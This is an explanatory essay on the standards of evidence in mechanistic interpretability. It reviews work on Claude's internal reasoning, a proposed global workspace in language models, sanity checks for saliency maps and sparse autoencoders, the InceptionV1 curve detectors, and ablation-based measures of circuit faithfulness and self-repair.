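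"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and it calls its published examples a biased sample because they come from these successes. This bias hardly matters for an existence proof, since one sound example is enough to show that Claude sometimes reasons in two steps, but it matters a great deal for claims about how often Claude does so. Even if every successful graph showed two-step reasoning, the true share of prompts could be anywhere from about 25% to 100%, because the failed graphs don't show whether Claude reasoned that way.

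The introduction to "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" claims that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally. That is a claim about frequency, which case studies can't support if they only show that a mechanism exists. The paper's poetry study shows why. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", are often active before it begins the second line, and changing them then changes how the line ends. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they investigated. They can't tell whether Claude didn't plan in the other half or whether the replacement model they used to study it lacked features for the planned words.

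### An argument built from eight properties

In 2026 Anthropic researchers made a far more ambitious claim, based on a theory of human consciousness. Their summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models*, starts by noting that your brain adjusts your posture without your noticing, but you can describe an image that pops into your head. Global workspace theory explains the difference by proposing that the brain broadcasts some information to many specialised processes at once, and that this is the information we can report and reason with.

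In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim that language models have a set of representations that functions like a global workspace. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and they don't claim that models share the brain's architecture. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They find these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. Let h(ℓ, t) be the list of numbers that the model holds at layer ℓ and token t. The lens uses the matrix

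J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where the average runs over a thousand prompts, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ from t onwards. The matrix estimates how a small change at layer ℓ typically affects the final layer, now or later in the text. Researchers can multiply h(ℓ, t) by J(ℓ) and convert the result into scores for words, as the model does with its own final layer. This gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say. Each word has its own direction in activation space, and Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of activations that combine only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

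They then test for five functional properties of a workspace.

- **Report.** Asked to think of a sport, the model answered "Soccer". It answered "Rugby" after the researchers swapped the two directions. They also split other representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space, with only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder.
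- **Control.** When the model copied an unrelated sentence under instructions to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the lens's list. In a larger set of trials, the target concept almost never appeared without an instruction to think about it.
- **Reasoning.** The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and changing "spider" to "ant" makes it answer "6". Swaps of this kind produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.
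- **Flexible use.** Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength.
- **Selectivity.** Given a Spanish passage, the model named its language as French after a swap, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

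The selectivity experiment also shows that a representation can be present without affecting the model's output. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's word lists at similar rates whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text, but the swap had an effect only when the model had to report the language or reason from it. A researcher who read only the lists would have missed this difference between the tasks.

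The other three properties concern the structure of the network. J-space content is meaningful only in a middle band, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. It has limited capacity, with about 25 word directions active at a time, and it never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. It also seems to reach many other parts of the model. In the middle band, MLP layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content cut the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

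Gurnee and colleagues selected representations for one property, that the model can put them into words, and then found that they had other properties that a workspace should have. This is the kind of pattern that Cronbach and Meehl wanted as support for a name. The finding that the model can report these representations is the least surprising, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, because they defined the lens by its effect on the model's words. The results on selectivity are more persuasive because the account correctly predicts that some interventions will have no effect.

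The researchers also tested some rival explanations. One was that the "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", so that swapping it would change the answer without any reasoning. In that case, swapping "spider" and swapping "8" should take effect at the same depth, but the "spider" swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Another was that concepts might also affect the answer without going through the J-space. Swapping the part of a concept outside the J-space still changed the answer in 28% of trials. When the researchers held the relevant J-space content fixed, the figure fell to 6%, so most of the effect had passed through the J-space.

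The evidence for flexible use is weaker, since the ordinary swap failed in 60% of trials. Gurnee and colleagues show that failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and that swaps did particularly badly on number words. They give two possible explanations: the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may miss how the model represents them. The second would make the failures a fault of the instrument rather than a fact about the model. If researchers can attribute any failed swap to the lens, failed swaps can't count against the theory, so they would need an independent way to tell when the lens is at fault.

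The title refers to "language models", but the experiments centre on a few Claude models from one company. The paper lists how the workspace relates to model size among its open questions, and does not say whether smaller models have a workspace.

### An audit of causal claims

Gurnee and colleagues' tests of rival explanations address what economists call identification, which means showing that the evidence supports one causal explanation over others. This always requires assumptions. For example, if patching an attention head changes a model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", a researcher who concludes that the model normally uses this head to find the city has to assume that the patch did not activate a usually dormant pathway.

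Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers rarely state the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. They think authors tend to report a validation score, such as faithfulness or the size of a patching effect, as if it established the causal claim by itself. The score shows that something changed after an intervention, but not why the change supports one mechanism in particular.

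They audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model). They coded each paper on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 2 explicit without naming a basis for identification, 8 implicit |
| Identification assumptions in the main text | 0 with a dedicated section, 6 with partial discussion, 4 with nothing explicit |
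| Falsifiability | 0 with a test that could refute an assumption, 3 with a partial check, 7 with neither |
| Validation score treated as causal support | 5 fully, 3 partly, 2 not at all |

The two papers that distinguished validation from identification were mainly about the failings of existing methods. Lin and Liu infer that authors make the distinction only when it is their research question. Ten papers are too few to show that this holds across the field, especially since Lin and Liu picked them deliberately rather than at random and a single coder judged them all.

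To address some of these limits, they had two people independently code thirty papers. Raw agreement between the coders ranged from 57% to 80%, but some of that would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.56 for the type of causal claim, 0.52 for falsifiability, 0.43 for treating validation as causal support, and 0.26 for stating assumptions. On stating assumptions, the coders agreed on 57% of papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance.

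Lin and Liu found that 19 of 30 papers treated a validation score as causal support when disagreements were resolved by a strict rule, and 26 did under a permissive one. The strict count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patching results have made authors in that area more careful, which is plausible but rests on very few papers.

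They consider their most robust result to be that none of the thirty papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, so they could not have seen such a section, and a count of zero was almost inevitable. The finding that none of the ten papers had one is better evidence, because the coder searched their main text.

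Several of the audit's descriptions of papers are also wrong or misleading. Lin and Liu write that the 2023 study of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small patched ten attention heads, but the circuit it reports has 26. They criticise the study for not addressing a concern about parallel pathways, which they credit to a paper published a year later. The 2023 study had already described one such pathway, in which backup heads take over when others are ablated. They also say that a well-known 2023 study of sparse autoencoders examined GPT-2, but it examined a one-layer transformer.

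These mistakes weaken the finding that eight of the ten papers fully or partly relied on validation scores, because that judgement requires close reading. They don't affect whether a paper has a section with a certain heading, which anyone can check. The audit's central distinction is still useful, and readers can apply it without relying on the counts. They should look for tests of the assumptions as well as a list of them, which is what Lin and Liu want papers to include. For example, holding the J-space fixed directly tested whether information outside it reached the answer by a separate route.

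### Rating methods instead of claims

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies three standards from the philosophy of science to interpretability claims. A claim should be falsifiable, so that a targeted test could prove it wrong; reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism; and predictive, so that researchers can use it to anticipate behaviour they have not yet seen.

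They rate four families of methods on these standards, and none meets all three. Sparse autoencoders get "maybe" on falsifiability and predictability but fail on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which are networks trained to reason through concepts chosen by experts, pass on falsifiability, get "maybe" on reproducibility and fail on predictability. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets "maybe" on the other two. Interpreting a model from its attention patterns fails on all three.

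Lee and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the ratings, so another researcher could not repeat the exercise. They do give reasons for doubting sparse autoencoders. In one study they cite, researchers found a feature for refusing requests using text in a chat format, but it did not carry over when they used ordinary web text. This is a problem of external validity, because the finding failed under new conditions. Repeating the original analysis on the original text might still have produced the same feature. Lee and colleagues count both failures to generalize and failures to repeat a result against reproducibility, which makes that rating hard to interpret.

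Rating whole methods also hides differences between claims. "This feature has something to do with gender" is difficult to refute with any method, but Lee and colleagues' own example is much easier to test. Suppose all the doctors in a translation model's training data are men, and one neuron is active whenever the model translates "doctor" with a masculine word. The neuron might respond to the profession or to the doctor's sex. The two readings fit the training data equally well but predict different results for a sentence about a female doctor. A researcher who commits to one reading has made a falsifiable claim, whether she found the neuron with a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

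### The criteria that authors use

Interpretability researchers take their standards from several fields. Lin and Liu borrow from econometrics. Lee and colleagues cite Karl Popper on falsifiability and use the terms internal, external and construct validity to discuss what can go wrong with benchmarks.

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "qualitative investigations" and consider them "ultimately the best judge of a method's value". They use "qualitative" in a different sense from Guba. They are thinking of biology, and compare their tools to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries people make with it. A discovery has to be true before it can count in an instrument's favour, so the case studies need checks that don't depend on attribution graphs.

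Some of their practices still match the trustworthiness techniques closely. They publish interactive versions of their graphs so that readers can compare the simplified diagrams with the more detailed material behind them. This serves confirmability, because others can question how the researchers grouped and named the features. They also warn that they chose successful examples and give the success rate, which helps readers judge how far the findings transfer to other prompts.

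The workspace paper went through something close to peer debriefing. Anthropic invited comments from several experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They also mark where their commentary discusses findings made after their first draft.

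Morse and colleagues prefer checks during a study to certification afterwards because questions raised during the study can lead to new experiments. Dehaene and Naccache are well placed to notice where the analogy with the brain fails, because they helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired the paper. But they also have an interest in the theory's success, so agreement from researchers who reject the theory would be stronger evidence that the name "global workspace" fits.

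## When observation alone is good evidence

Many findings in single-model case studies come from observation. A researcher records activations or reads weights without changing the network, and describes what she sees. This can be good evidence even without a comparison, although Campbell and Stanley's criticism of one-shot case studies suggests that it would be nearly worthless. Robert Hooke, for example, had no control group when he saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, and he was right that they were there.

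### The argument for looking

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, Anthropic, March 2024) argues that interpretability should rely more on this kind of discovery because the field is young. Interpretability researchers have not even agreed that "features" are the right units for describing a network. Young sciences often begin with qualitative findings. Biologists, for example, had to recognise cells before they could count white blood cells. A mature science has a short list of rival theories, so a single number can decide between them. But a physicist in the 1800s who wondered why the sun shines could not have listed nuclear physics, and no summary number would have suggested it.

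They also argue that summary statistics hide most of the data. Anscombe's quartet, a famous teaching example, consists of four small datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. When plotted, one forms a smooth curve and another forms a straight line with a single stray point.

Researchers can also measure a number carefully without checking that it tracks the property they care about. Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own team, which tried tanh regularisation, a change to how sparse autoencoders are trained. The summary statistics looked promising, but when the researchers later inspected the features themselves, they found that the statistics were misleading.

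*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder can reproduce most of the variation in activations without finding the features that produced them. The experiment used artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200, and trained four designs of autoencoder to recover the set. Researchers often judge autoencoders by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found only 3), while the fourth recovered 99.9% of them. With a real network nobody has the list of true features, so a researcher who saw 67% would not know that her autoencoder had missed nearly all of them.

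Olah and Jermyn argue that a qualitative result deserves trust when it shows a "signal of structure", a pattern that can't be noise or an artefact of measurement and so must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands it. A flaw in a lens can distort an image, but it can't produce rows of cells. Their example from interpretability is a set of weights in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah had studied earlier. They add that such a pattern counts even if the researcher cherry-picked it. The cells Hooke saw would have been real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

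Some of the connections between pairs of neurons in InceptionV1 are 5 × 5 grids of weights. If a coin toss decided the sign of each weight, a grid would match one particular arc with probability 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. A researcher who searched a thousand grids would have about a 1 in 34,000 chance of finding that arc by luck. But if she had no particular arc in mind, and ten thousand different shapes would have impressed her equally, her chance of finding at least one would be about 26%. The InceptionV1 weights are convincing because the same arc recurs, rotated, across a family of neurons. A researcher can therefore predict the other grids from the first, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

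### Patterns that don't come from training

A pattern can be too regular to be noise and still reveal nothing about what the network learned. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge this for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Much of the striking detail in such a map may come from the photograph rather than the network.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps after each layer. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them. It memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Maps that do depend on what the network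 has learned should change substantially in both tests.

Simple gradient maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would alter the classifier's score, changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. With two other methods, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pixels that counted for and against the answer no longer matched the original map. One of these two methods multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, so a black background stays blank whatever the network has learned. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

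The choice of images affects the result of these tests, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed with images that contained more than one object. One network learned to name the shape in an image and another the digit. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because its maps highlighted the object each network had learned to name. In a photograph of a single bird, by contrast, an outline of the bird may look much the same as a map of what the network relied on. A failed randomisation test therefore casts doubt on a method for the images tested, but doesn't show that the method always fails.

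The choice of dataset can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, Google's language model. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often seemed to share a simple theme, but in another dataset the same neuron seemed to represent something else. This is partly because each dataset covers only a small part of the English language. For example, a neuron might respond most to sentences about the Colosseum in a collection of travel guides, and to sentences about boxing arenas in a sports archive. Checking a second dataset would expose this error, but randomising the network would not.

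Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the trained model
- a copy with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
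- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings (the list of numbers with which the model first represents each token)
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, basing each description on texts that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature too. The scores for the random networks were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

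Random networks can have features that are easy to describe because text already has structure. Suppose a layer receives activations x = Dz, where z is a vector of mostly zeros with an entry for each word or property, and D assigns a direction to each entry. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve this structure or even strengthen it.

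For example, one feature in a randomised Pythia model activated on the word "small", and Llama described it as responding to adjectives of size. A reader who saw only the description and the top examples could easily conclude that training had given the model a concept of size.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while features in random models mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the largest model, only the trained version had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. A feature that responds to "gladiator", "Senate" and "Caesar" is therefore better evidence of learning than one that responds only to "Rome". The result also supports Olah and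 Jermyn's warning about summary statistics, since the average score did not show a difference that is visible in the features.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay near a random starting direction. Descriptions of these features predicted their activity with about 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder. But "near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, or an angle of up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space of about 2,300 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this limit left plenty of room for learning. In a stricter version, which fixed at random the pattern each feature responded to, only about 30% of features scored above 70%. The experiment is a good reason to distrust a high average score, but weaker evidence that a random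 dictionary is as good as a trained one.

### Falsifiable hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trust images less than Olah and Jermyn do. They argue that a vivid image makes people feel they understand something whether or not the image is accurate, so researchers should be most sceptical of the images that seem most intuitive. They borrow an example of a neuron that responds to visual noise, such as television static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal image might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it.

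Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to turn impressions from observation into hypotheses that could be proved false. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" doesn't qualify, because nobody knows what "foundation" means. "Networks contain feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some would not show that they matter. A strong hypothesis would be that removing curve-selective neurons reduces accuracy on round objects, and that removing more selective neurons reduces it more. Leavitt and Morcos cite a well-known neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers ablated it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

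The two pairs of authors agree on more than their titles suggest. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential for building understanding, and Olah and Jermyn warn that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. Both pairs want researchers to check that a method's results depend on the network, and both use saliency maps as a warning. They disagree about what researchers should do before they have a hypothesis. Leavitt and Morcos worry that an idea nobody can quantify may be unfalsifiable, while Olah and Jermyn worry that researchers will quantify the wrong thing.

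Both worries are reasonable, but they apply to different claims. Observation can establish that certain weights contain structure, as Olah and Jermyn say. The claim that certain neurons detect curves, and that the network uses them to detect curves, goes further and implies predictions. Leavitt and Morcos include the early work on InceptionV1 in a list of research that relies only on visual or qualitative properties. This is unfair to that work's study of curve detectors, which made many such predictions.

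### Seven arguments for curve detectors

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claims that a family of neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 detects curves, with each neuron responding most strongly to a different orientation. Each of the paper's seven arguments is evidence against a different way the claim could be wrong.

| Evidence | Finding | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | Images generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible contain curves | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs |
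| Real photographs | Strong activations go with good curves, moderate ones with flawed curves | The optimised images are unlike anything the neuron normally responds to |
| Drawn curves | Neurons respond near the expected orientation, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners | The neuron detects clocks, wheels or lines in general |
| Rotated photographs | As one neuron's activity fades, the next neuron's begins | The neurons are unrelated and only look like a family |
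| Incoming weights | The weights combine earlier line and curve detectors into a larger curve | The neuron has a second major trigger that the test images happened to lack |
| Outgoing weights | Later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected | The curve detectors are a by-product that the network ignores |
| Hand-written weights | A circuit with weights set by hand behaves much like the original | The explanation is too vague or incomplete to produce the behaviour |

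*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the image experiments. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of these neurons show clocks, so a researcher who looked only at the top examples might have called it a clock detector. Drawings of plain curves ruled this out, because some activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average. The researchers also drew angles, in case the neurons responded to any shape with the right orientation. The neurons did respond to some angles, but more strongly as the corners became rounder.

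Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand for one neuron, without seeing how strongly each had activated it. He had drawn the same number at random from each band of activation, so weak and negative responses were as well represented as strong ones. Strong activations reliably coincided with curves, but weak activations were far more common and harder to explain. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each band by its frequency and strength, good and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's activity.

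They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and show visualisations that reveal faint curves in photographs Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. This may be right, but the visualisations are based on the previous layer, which has its own curve detectors, so the visualisations might show curves where a person would see none. A second person's labels would have been a better check.

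The weights also provide evidence. Each curve detector receives positive input from earlier detectors of similar orientation at points along an arc, and negative input from detectors of the opposite orientation. This pattern rotates from one neuron to the next. The researchers then used this explanation to write their own weights, and in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of curvatures and orientations. This is a demanding test, because nobody could work out which weights to write from a vague explanation. It shows that the explanation is sufficient to produce the behaviour on drawn curves, but not that it is complete, and Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

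The seven arguments are a good example of triangulation because they draw on photographs, drawings and the weights, and an error with one, such as an unusual collection of photographs or a misread weight, doesn't change the others. The methods are only partly independent, though, because the researchers interpreted the weights using names they had given to earlier neurons based on images. One group also did all the work, so there was no triangulation between investigators.

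The study also involved prolonged engagement. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months. They report that they had understood the basics at first glance, which would worry Guba, who distrusted unchanged first impressions. But with the extra time they found things they had missed. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could dramatically alter a neuron's response, and the family of detectors did not cover every orientation. A supposed curve detector in the next layer, which had puzzling responses at two other angles, turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that fill earlier gaps and are not apparent from single neurons.

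None of the seven arguments compares InceptionV1 with a randomised copy. The comparison is hardly needed for the weights, since independent random numbers would not form rotating arcs, but it would have been a useful check on the optimised images. Guba's criteria encourage long and varied study, and varied sampling would expose a problem like the one in BERT. But they include nothing like a randomised network, which is a comparison group in Campbell and Stanley's sense. Researchers who followed only the qualitative criteria could spend months with a saliency method before noticing that its output did not depend on the network.

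### A procedure for observational claims

Suppose a researcher thinks that a feature in a language model represents ancient Rome. She can test this by observation in six steps.

1. **State what should and should not activate the feature.** She should write down her predictions, including near misses such as ancient Athens, before collecting more examples.

2. **Sample from the whole range of activation.** She should draw texts at random from each band, including zero, and repeat this with at least one very different dataset. Suppose that strong activations make up 1% of the active cases, with an average strength of 10, and that 95% of them concern ancient Rome. The other 99% have an average strength of 1, and 20% of them concern ancient Rome. The top examples then suggest a nearly perfect label, but only 21% of active cases fit it. Weighted by strength, as in the curve study, the figure is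 still only 27%.

3. **Label the texts without seeing the activations.** A second person should label them too. If the feature is active on a text that neither of them thinks is about ancient Rome, it should count against the label, even if a later visualisation suggests a faint connection.

4. **Randomise each possible source of the pattern separately.** Random network weights show whether the pattern requires training, and a constrained autoencoder shows whether it requires a learned dictionary. The researcher should compare both the examples and the scores, since either can look the same when the other has changed. A feature that survives in a random network may still be real in the trained one, but she can't cite it as something the model learned.

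5. **Read the connections on both sides.** The feature's inputs should be able to produce the claimed response, and later components should use it in ways that fit the label. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lets readers see each neuron's 50 strongest connections to the layers before and after it, so that they don't have to rely on the authors' selection. Even this leaves out the many weak connections, whose combined effect could be large.

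6. **Publish a random selection next to the best examples.** The researcher should also report how many features she looked at before choosing this one. A reader can then judge whether the chosen feature is typical.

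## Testing by intervention whether the account is true of the model

Suppose a researcher has carried out these observational checks on an attention head and found that its output at the word "of" differs reliably between landmarks in Rome and landmarks in Paris. The output therefore contains information about the city, but more recordings of the same kind won't show whether the model uses that information.

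*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates four claims: that information is present, that the model uses it, that a component does a particular job, and that several components depend on one another in a particular way. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. Studies of human vision illustrate the difference between presence and use. Neuroscientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

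The researcher has to intervene to show that the model uses a component she has found, and that the component does a particular job. She usually starts by removing the component, then removes everything except its circuit, then checks that other behaviours survive, and finally tests predictions about what the component passes on.

### Necessity

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, measure this as

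necessity = 1 − (performance with the component ablated / performance of the whole model)

If ablating twelve heads lowers the model's performance on landmark prompts from 3.0 to 1.5, their necessity is 50%. That figure needs a comparison, because removing almost anything from a network does some damage. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to also ablate random components of matched size. If ablating twelve random heads lowers performance by 1.3, there is little reason to think the chosen twelve are special.

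The researcher also has to decide what to put in the component's place. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, used average outputs instead of zeros because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Replacing an output with its average removes only the information that varies among the prompts averaged, so the study computed its averages from sentences with three different names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

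The same problem could arise with the Colosseum. An average over prompts that all ask for a landmark's city erases which landmark the prompt names but keeps the information that the answer is a city, so a head that supplies that information would look useless.

### Self-repair

A small effect after ablation is harder to interpret than a large one, because other components can compensate for the one removed. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads took over and the model's performance fell very little. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies how often such compensation happens on ordinary text.

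They measured performance by the logit of the correct next word, which is the raw score that the model gives a word before turning scores into probabilities. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to that logit by itself, without passing through any later component. Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded how far the logit moved. If later components didn't react, the logit would fall by the amount of the lost direct effect. They define the difference as

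self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In experiments on models of several families and sizes, later layers compensated for the removal of an attention head. This self-repair was incomplete and very irregular. The amount varied widely from word to word for the same head, and sometimes the model did better without the head than with it.

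Some self-repair is just arithmetic. Before computing its final logits, a language model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and ablation enlarges the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

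Another cause is a later component that partly cancels the head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3. The logit would fall by the same amount if there were no such neuron, but a backup head that had been contributing nothing added 0.7 once the original head was removed.

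The figure of 0.3 is a fair measure of what the head achieves in the intact model if the later component is the cancelling neuron, but it is far too low if that component is the backup head, because the original head produced the whole effect until the researcher removed it. She can tell which case she has by recording the later component's contribution before and after the ablation. The cancelling neuron's contribution goes from −0.7 to 0, and the backup head's goes from 0 to 0.7.

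Rushing and Nanda call ablation an unreliable tool for this reason, but they worry less about its use in finding circuits. Finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component belongs, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when their effects are underestimated. Heads near the cut-off may still be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the normalisation most, or holding the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation.

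Ablating a component can also make it seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region impaired singing at once, while birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that receive its signals. A network with fixed weights can't recover over time, so a researcher who suspects this kind of disruption has to compare several ways of ablating the component.

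### Sufficiency, with and without a baseline

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researcher ablates everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. She needs this test as well as the test for necessity. A head is sufficient but not necessary when it and another head can each do the job alone, and necessary but not sufficient when the model needs both.

Wang and colleagues write F(M) for the average performance of the whole model and F(C) for its average performance when only the circuit C is intact. In their task, performance is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. They measure faithfulness by the gap

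|F(M) − F(C)|

and a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. Researchers often turn this into a percentage, and the result depends on how they do it.

Suppose that the whole model's logit for the right city exceeds its logit for a wrong city by an average of 3.0 on a set of landmark prompts. With the circuit alone, the difference is 2.4. With every component ablated, it is still 1.0, perhaps because the right cities in this set are more common words than the wrong ones.

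- Without a baseline, the score is 2.4 / 3.0 = 80%. The circuit performs at 80% of the model's level, but this includes the 1.0 that remains when nothing is working. An empty circuit would score 33%.
- With everything ablated as the baseline, the score is (2.4 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 70%. The circuit restores 70% of the performance that ablating everything destroys, and an empty circuit would score 0%.

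The 70% is the better measure of what the circuit contributes. Papers use both forms. The sufficiency score in Barez and colleagues' framework has no baseline, while their "loss recovery" score, for methods that reconstruct activations, has one. Readers can convert between the two forms only if a paper reports all three underlying numbers.

A baseline can distort the result when the model barely beats it. If the whole model scored 1.1 and the circuit 1.3, the second formula would give 300%. Both formulas also hide errors that cancel in the average. Suppose the model scores 4 on each landmark in Paris and 2 on each landmark in Rome, while the circuit does the reverse. With equal numbers of each, both formulas would give 100%, even though the circuit's score differs from the model's on every prompt.

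### Missing and surplus components

A faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose two separate groups of heads, A and B, can each find the city, and the model answers correctly if either succeeds. A researcher who has found only A will measure no gap between the performance of A alone and that of the whole model.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a test of completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap

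|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where "\ K" means "with K removed". If the researcher removes A from both, her circuit is empty and scores 1.0, while the model still has B and scores 3.0. The gap of 2.0 shows that she has missed something.

Trying every subset is impractical, because a circuit of only twenty components has over a million. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and subsets found by a greedy search that removed components one by one to make the gap as large as possible. Only the greedy search exposed serious gaps in their circuit, so a completeness test that uses only random subsets is easier to pass.

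A circuit can also contain components that do nothing. Minimality requires that for every component v there is some subset K of the other components for which

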